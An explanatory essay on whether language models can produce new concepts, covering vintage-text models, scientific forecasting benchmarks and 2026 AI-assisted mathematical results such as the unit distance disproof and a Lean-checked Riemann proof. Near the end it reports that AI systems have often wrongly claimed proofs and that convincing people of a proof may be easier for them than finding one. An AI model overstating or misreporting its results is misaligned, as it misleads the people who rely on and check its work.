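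The training text was not strictly from before 1900, either. Hla, writing as mhla, notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard base model trained on 22 billion tokens "includes some post-1900 data". Version 6 appears to descend from that base. Hla has since trained a separate series on filtered text, along with *GPT-1905*, which has the same number of parameters but was trained on about 40 billion tokens of pre-1905 text. That corpus covers Lorentz's theory of the electron and Max Planck's early work, but not special relativity, so it is closer to what Einstein could have read.

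### What surprise at later events measures

Because the models are too weak to rediscover theories, researchers have also measured how well they predict descriptions of later events. The usual measure is bits per byte, which is the total surprisal of a text in bits divided by its length in bytes:

bits per byte = total surprisal in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

If a 100-byte description has a total surprisal of 83.2 nats, that equals 120 bits, or 1.2 bits per byte. With a suitable coding scheme, the model could compress the text to about 120 bits. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows comparison between models that split text differently.

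Levine and colleagues used Talkie to score the surprise of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues did the same with several vintage models and 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, which run from 1700 to 2025. Surprise was higher for events after the vintage models' cutoffs than for earlier ones, but it stayed comparatively flat for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model.

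This suggests that the cutoffs had an effect, but it does not measure how well a model predicts future events. Later events involve new names and words, such as "television" or "Sputnik", which raise the surprisal even if the model could have predicted the event. Luo and colleagues also included the year in the scored text, so some of the surprisal may come from an unfamiliar date.

A rise in surprise is not a reliable sign of the training cutoff either. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese trained on text up to 1840 and tested on histories that narrate events year by year. Its surprise relative to that of a modern model rose for later years. But the same kind of rise, by a ratio of 1.09, appeared in a GPT-2 model whose training data included the test history. The paper concludes that the rise reflects how much of each year's record a model has trained on.

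Talkie's programming test comes closer to new concepts, because programming languages did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues gave the model a few Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The idea of an inverse was surely in its training text and the notation was in the prompt, so this is a new combination, although the model applied an old idea in a field that the text did not cover.

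### Why the results of such tests are hard to interpret

If a vintage model fails to discover relativity, it may simply be too weak. Felin and Holweg cite an estimate that leading models of early 2024 had been trained on 13 trillion tokens, which is 50 times Talkie's corpus and nearly 600 times that of GPT-1900. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Comparing the vintage model with one of the same size trained on modern text would help to interpret a failure. If the modern model can't derive the consequences of relativity even when given the postulates, then the vintage model's failure is little evidence about whether models can form new concepts.

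A model could appear to succeed because later knowledge leaked into its training. Old books can carry modern introductions, and archives misdate some documents. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for anachronisms, but facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal still reached an earlier version of Talkie, and facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany reached the current one. A single modern textbook could expose a model to relativity in the same way. Later knowledge can also enter during training after the text-prediction stage, since a modern Claude model judged Talkie's replies as it learned to converse. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training TypewriterLM only on answers whose words came from historical documents, apart from a short list of function words.

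Rewards and prompts can also convey the answer. Someone who rewards a model for good reasoning about the photoelectric effect already knows the accepted explanation, and may reward replies that lean towards it. The choice of evidence in a prompt is also a hint. Einstein had to decide for himself which puzzles were important. If scientists in 1900 had a thousand puzzling observations and the prompt presents the three that mattered, the model doesn't have to search through 166 million possible sets of three.

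### Forecasting recent advances

Testing current models on discoveries made after their training ended avoids the weakness of vintage models, but some other problems remain. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They turned these into 17,429 questions about whether and when an advance would happen, which method would achieve it, and how one might achieve it. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

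GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79.2% of the time for advances made after its training cutoff, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 5.0 out of 10 when it had to propose a method itself, and the lowest part of that score, 3.3, was for agreement with the method researchers had used. Recognising a promising idea was clearly easier for the model than producing the same one, although its proposals were not necessarily bad, since another approach might also have worked.

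None of the models did much better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen, and GPT-5.4 scored 49.1%. This is weaker evidence about forecasting than it seems, because GPT-5.4 scored only about 50.3% on advances from before its cutoff. If a model cannot tell which results already exist, the questions may be testing its knowledge of narrow details. Access to earlier literature through web search improved the forecasts but did not remove the errors.

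All six models also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 5 to 36 months. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a systematic bias, but the way they chose the advances would produce some of it. If an advance is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, five years is a sensible guess. But a collection that ends after two years contains only the early arrivals, so the guess will look years too late for those.

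Most of the advances in the collection probably needed no new concept, but one of the published examples comes close to needing one. Researchers found two drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine and favour one direction of a reversible reaction there. In mice, one of these drugs strengthened pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 was given four options, including this approach, and chose a more conventional one, a drug that only partially activates the receptor. When asked for a date, it answered November 2029, almost four years after the result had appeared in December 2025.

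## What the mathematical results of 2026 show

Open mathematical problems avoid two weaknesses of the tests on old text and recent science. The answer to an unsolved problem cannot have leaked into the training data, and mathematicians or software can check a proposed proof line by line. In 2026, language models solved several well-known open problems, alone or with a mathematician.

### The unit distance problem

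In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid so that most points had others one unit away in many directions.

The grid points at distance √m from a given point correspond to the ways of writing m as a² + b², where a and b are integers. For m = 5 there are eight, (±1, ±2) and (±2, ±1). For 65 = 5 × 13 there are 16, and for 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 there are 32. Multiplying m by a new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of points. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √m turns all these distances into 1.

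However, the primes get larger and √m has to fit inside the grid, so the number of unit distances grows only as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. Most experts agreed, although the best proven upper limit on the exponent, from 1984, was 4/3.

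OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal reasoning model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians from outside the company published a simplified proof with their comments. One of them, Will Sawin, obtained a specific value for δ in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), which OpenAI gives as 0.014.

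### How number theory produces points in the plane

A grid point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi. Dividing one such number by its mirror image can give a number of absolute value 1, such as

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5

Adding this number to any point moves the point exactly one unit. The new proof uses larger number systems, which give far more of these unit steps.

A number field extends the ordinary fractions with the roots of a polynomial, and its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its elements. The system that contains i has degree 2. The proof uses fields of degree 2f, where f grows without limit, and in outline it works like this:

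1. Each number in the field has f complex coordinates. The field's integers, divided by a suitable whole number, form a regular lattice in the space of these coordinates.
2. Find many lattice points whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. These are the unit steps.
3. Take all the points of the lattice, or of a shifted copy of it, whose coordinates have absolute value at most R. A unit step from any point within R − 1 leads to another point in this set.
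4. Keep only one coordinate of each point. It is a complex number, so it gives a point in the plane, and points that differ by a unit step are still one unit apart.

Suppose this produces at most Aᶠ points and at least Bᶠ pairs, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f. The exponent is then at least log B / log A for every f. For example, if A = 1,000 and B = 1,100, this lower bound is about 1.014.

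The number of unit steps must therefore grow exponentially with f, at a high enough rate. In a suitable field, a prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors. Choosing how to divide k copies between the two factors of each pair gives (k + 1)ᶠ products. If these fall into h classes, comparing products in the same class gives numbers that yield at least (k + 1)ᶠ/h unit steps, as 2 + i yielded one above. As long as h grows at a fixed exponential rate, a large enough k makes the number of unit steps grow quickly enough.

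The last requirement is an infinite sequence of fields in which h does not grow too quickly and 101 always splits. Work by Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s provides one. Number theorists had already used such fields to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings, but had not connected them with distances between points in the plane.

The model's own proof was more complicated, because it used many primes instead of one. Sawin suggested the simplification after reading it.

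### How the model found the connection

OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. A passage quoted by Alon and colleagues begins with the observation that the best arrangements can always be described with algebraic numbers, though possibly of enormous degree. It then raises the possibility that the degree is "a source of possible counterexamples", and concludes that number fields "deserve a closer look". Arul Shankar, another of the nine, reports that the model tried ideas from many areas and put most of its effort into counterexamples. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked methodically towards the proof.

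The question alone gives little reason to think of number fields, so written reasoning seems to have led the model to an improbable answer. However, the published text is abridged, and as Gowers points out, much of the model's thinking may take place behind each written step.

The result also counts against Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model's answers reflect how often its training text repeats a view. The literature overwhelmingly favoured Erdős's conjecture, but the model worked mostly on disproving it.

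Sawin explains why mathematicians had not found this route. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one number field and use more and more primes. Each prime gives more unit steps but also requires more points, and in the long run this trade-off is the same in every field. Someone who tried several fields would get Erdős's bound each time and see no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of increasing the degree, but considered it intimidating and unlikely to work.

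Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, tried to estimate how hard the proof was to find. He imagines giving an expert a sequence of hints, encoded in k bits, that is just enough to reconstruct the proof. An expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ sequences, so he measures difficulty as roughly

2ᵏ + t

where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the right hints. This is close to the surprisal of the decisive steps. A model that finds the right hints with probability 2⁻ᵏ needs about 2ᵏ attempts on average.

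The first hint would be to look for a counterexample. It would provide one bit of information to someone who thought both outcomes equally likely, but about 4.3 bits to someone who gave the conjecture a 95% chance of being true. At Sawin's suggestion, Gowers adds a later hint to try number fields of increasing degree. He guesses that the full sequence of hints is fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distances. That proof needed several surprising ideas. Gowers would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

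Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, calls it the first autonomous result by an AI that he finds exciting in itself. He suggests that a famous problem may have such a short solution because the specialists believed the wrong answer or did not know the relevant field. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the nine mathematicians could have found a counterexample themselves with as much effort as they put into studying this one. But she adds that without the model's proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble such a group or look for a counterexample.

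People therefore had little part in finding the proof beyond choosing the problem and running the model. Afterwards, they checked the proof, shortened it, connected it with earlier work that the model had not properly cited, and calculated an exponent. Sawin also considered whether the method could settle two related problems, about the number of distinct distances and about unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both.

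### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … . Extended to complex numbers, the function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points have real part 1/2.

The Riemann hypothesis, if true, limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the example of the primes up to a million. There are 78,498, and a formula that goes back to Gauss predicts about 78,627. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

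On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of an argument. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

A proof checker can only confirm that the code proves the statement written in it, so the reviewers also checked the statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the statement matched the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, and that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A bug in Lean is unlikely to have let a faulty proof through, because several independently written checkers accepted the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent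 Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider classes that number theorists study. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved as of 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

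### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student. He says he chose the direction of the work. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting, with polynomials in place of whole numbers.

Stepanov's method bounds the number N of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so N is at most D. If the polynomial also vanishes to order m at each solution, as (x − 1)³ vanishes to order 3 at x = 1, each solution counts m times and N is at most D/m. This repeated vanishing is called multiplicity, and derivatives are used to detect it. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method does not carry over to them directly.

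Alpöge says that he was already combining two ideas in a toy version of the problem and that he guided the work to the right setting for the full one. Part of the inspiration came from an argument in OpenAI's mathematical results, which he had recognised as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. The new proof replaces derivatives with theta lifts, which convert one highly symmetric function into another. A chain of these lifts imitates repeated vanishing.

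From that point on, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His main example is the length of the chain. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested √X lifts, or a thousand when X = 1,000,000. He says Claude made tens of contributions like this, and he credits it with the technical mastery that made his vague intuitions work. Some of the proof uses advanced theory that he does not know well. He based his description of those parts on a summary by Claude and warns that it might make no sense.

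The Lean checkers verified the theorem but cannot verify this division of credit. Alpöge works for Claude's developer, which was about to go public when he announced the proof. But he admits that he understands little of the argument, which makes him less likely to be understating his own share.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working on a 900-page proof without AI. He released it as an incomplete draft after Alpöge's announcement, and others are still checking it. If it is correct, research without AI was close to proving the same theorem.

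### Whether the Riemann proof contains new ideas

Nobody can yet say with confidence which ideas in the proof are new. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of some of the methods. Datta reports that one team compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. But as of late November, there was no full exposition that a mathematician could read.

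The length of the code is a poor guide to its originality. The proof depends directly only on Mathlib, so the code must also prove any known theory it uses that Mathlib lacks. Some of the 17 million lines may therefore be standard mathematics, others may be repetitive, and a new idea could take up only a few hundred.

Expert expectations do not settle the question either. Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, so a proof of either kind would fit his prediction. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the result to Move 37, AlphaGo's unexpected move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The comparison reflects how surprising the result is, but nobody can tell whether the proof contains a new idea until someone has understood the argument.

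### The Jacobian conjecture and the Navier–Stokes equations

In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Akhil Mathew, of the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem to Alpöge. The conjecture concerns polynomial functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It says that if such a function scales volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. A counterexample is much easier to check than to find, because a checker only needs to calculate the factor and confirm that two inputs give the same output. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians verified the result independently.

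The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version of the associated prize problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The approach came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Scientific American explains. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers in this area now use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way. The joint certification of 21 November covers only the Riemann proof, so it is not evidence for either Navier–Stokes claim.

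### Successes and failures

Headlines about solved problems leave out the attempts that failed. Wood makes the same point about the many times an AI has wrongly claimed a proof. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that a run with a fixed budget solved 2 of the 68 problems (about 3%) in its FrontierMath Erdős set. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement does not give the collection's size.

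In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, had found a new result about the zeta function but not a proof.

The failures matter for estimating how reliable the models are, but much less for judging whether a model can ever reach such a result. A long proof that survives expert checking is very unlikely to be correct by luck, however many other attempts failed. The 3% success rate covers the whole list of problems and does not give the probability of solving any particular one, because the rate could be high on a few of them.

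### Known techniques or new ideas

The models may have produced these results by combining known techniques from different fields. If so, the solutions should break down into published results connected by a short sequence of hints. The models should succeed mostly on problems where experts lacked knowledge of another field or had given up on the right approach, and they should succeed less often as the necessary sequence of hints gets longer.

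The unit distance proof fits this description. Its main ingredients were in the literature, and Alon and colleagues could present a complete proof in a few pages. Thomas Bloom lists what a person would have needed to find the proof: time to think about the problem, a serious attempt to disprove the conjecture, faith in other number fields, and enough knowledge of the relevant theory. Few people met all these conditions, but none of the conditions requires a concept that mathematicians lacked.

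The other interpretation is that the models also produce new ideas. If so, after mathematicians have simplified a proof and traced its parts to earlier work, something should remain, such as a definition or method that they then use on other problems. Models should also sometimes solve problems that no existing technique comes close to solving.

Some evidence also suggests that models can produce new ideas. Alon and colleagues identify the use of fields of ever-increasing degree as a novel ingredient, and Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". The original idea here was a way of combining known things, so the two interpretations overlap. As with special relativity, whether the result was assembled from learned patterns depends partly on what one counts as a primitive.

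The Riemann proof could distinguish the two interpretations more clearly. If a readable version consists of Stepanov's method, theta lifts and other standard theory in an unexpected arrangement, the proof will be a much longer combination than the unit distance proof. If it needs a notion with no close precedent, it will be the best example so far of conceptual novelty, although the credit would depend on whether Alpöge or Claude introduced that notion.

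On either interpretation, the unit distance result is a correct answer that was improbable given the training text but was assembled from material in it. This contradicts Wolf's description of models as "manifold filling", at least if that means they never connect previously unrelated facts. It is consistent with Misra's view, which allows for creative connections between existing results.

### Fields without a proof checker

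These successes may not carry over to subjects without a proof checker. If a system solved 2 of 68 problems but answered all 68 confidently, its users would need some other way to find the two correct answers.

Experts checked the unit distance proof by reading it, so Lean was not essential to every result. Victor Wang, one of the nine, notes that this went smoothly because the argument was short. Checking a proof by reading is harder when a model writes badly. In August, Alpöge announced in a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", which would answer a long-standing question in geometry. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling the paper "so poorly written". Wood warns that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

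Mathematics also has an unusually complete written record. The definitions and theorems that a proof needs are often in print, whereas a biologist may depend on measurements that nobody has made. A model that is good at connecting published results would therefore have less to work with in biology. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

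Even within mathematics, these results cover only part of the work. People had posed all of these problems, so the models did not have to decide which questions or definitions were worth studying. Gowers guesses that AI will soon become good at that too.
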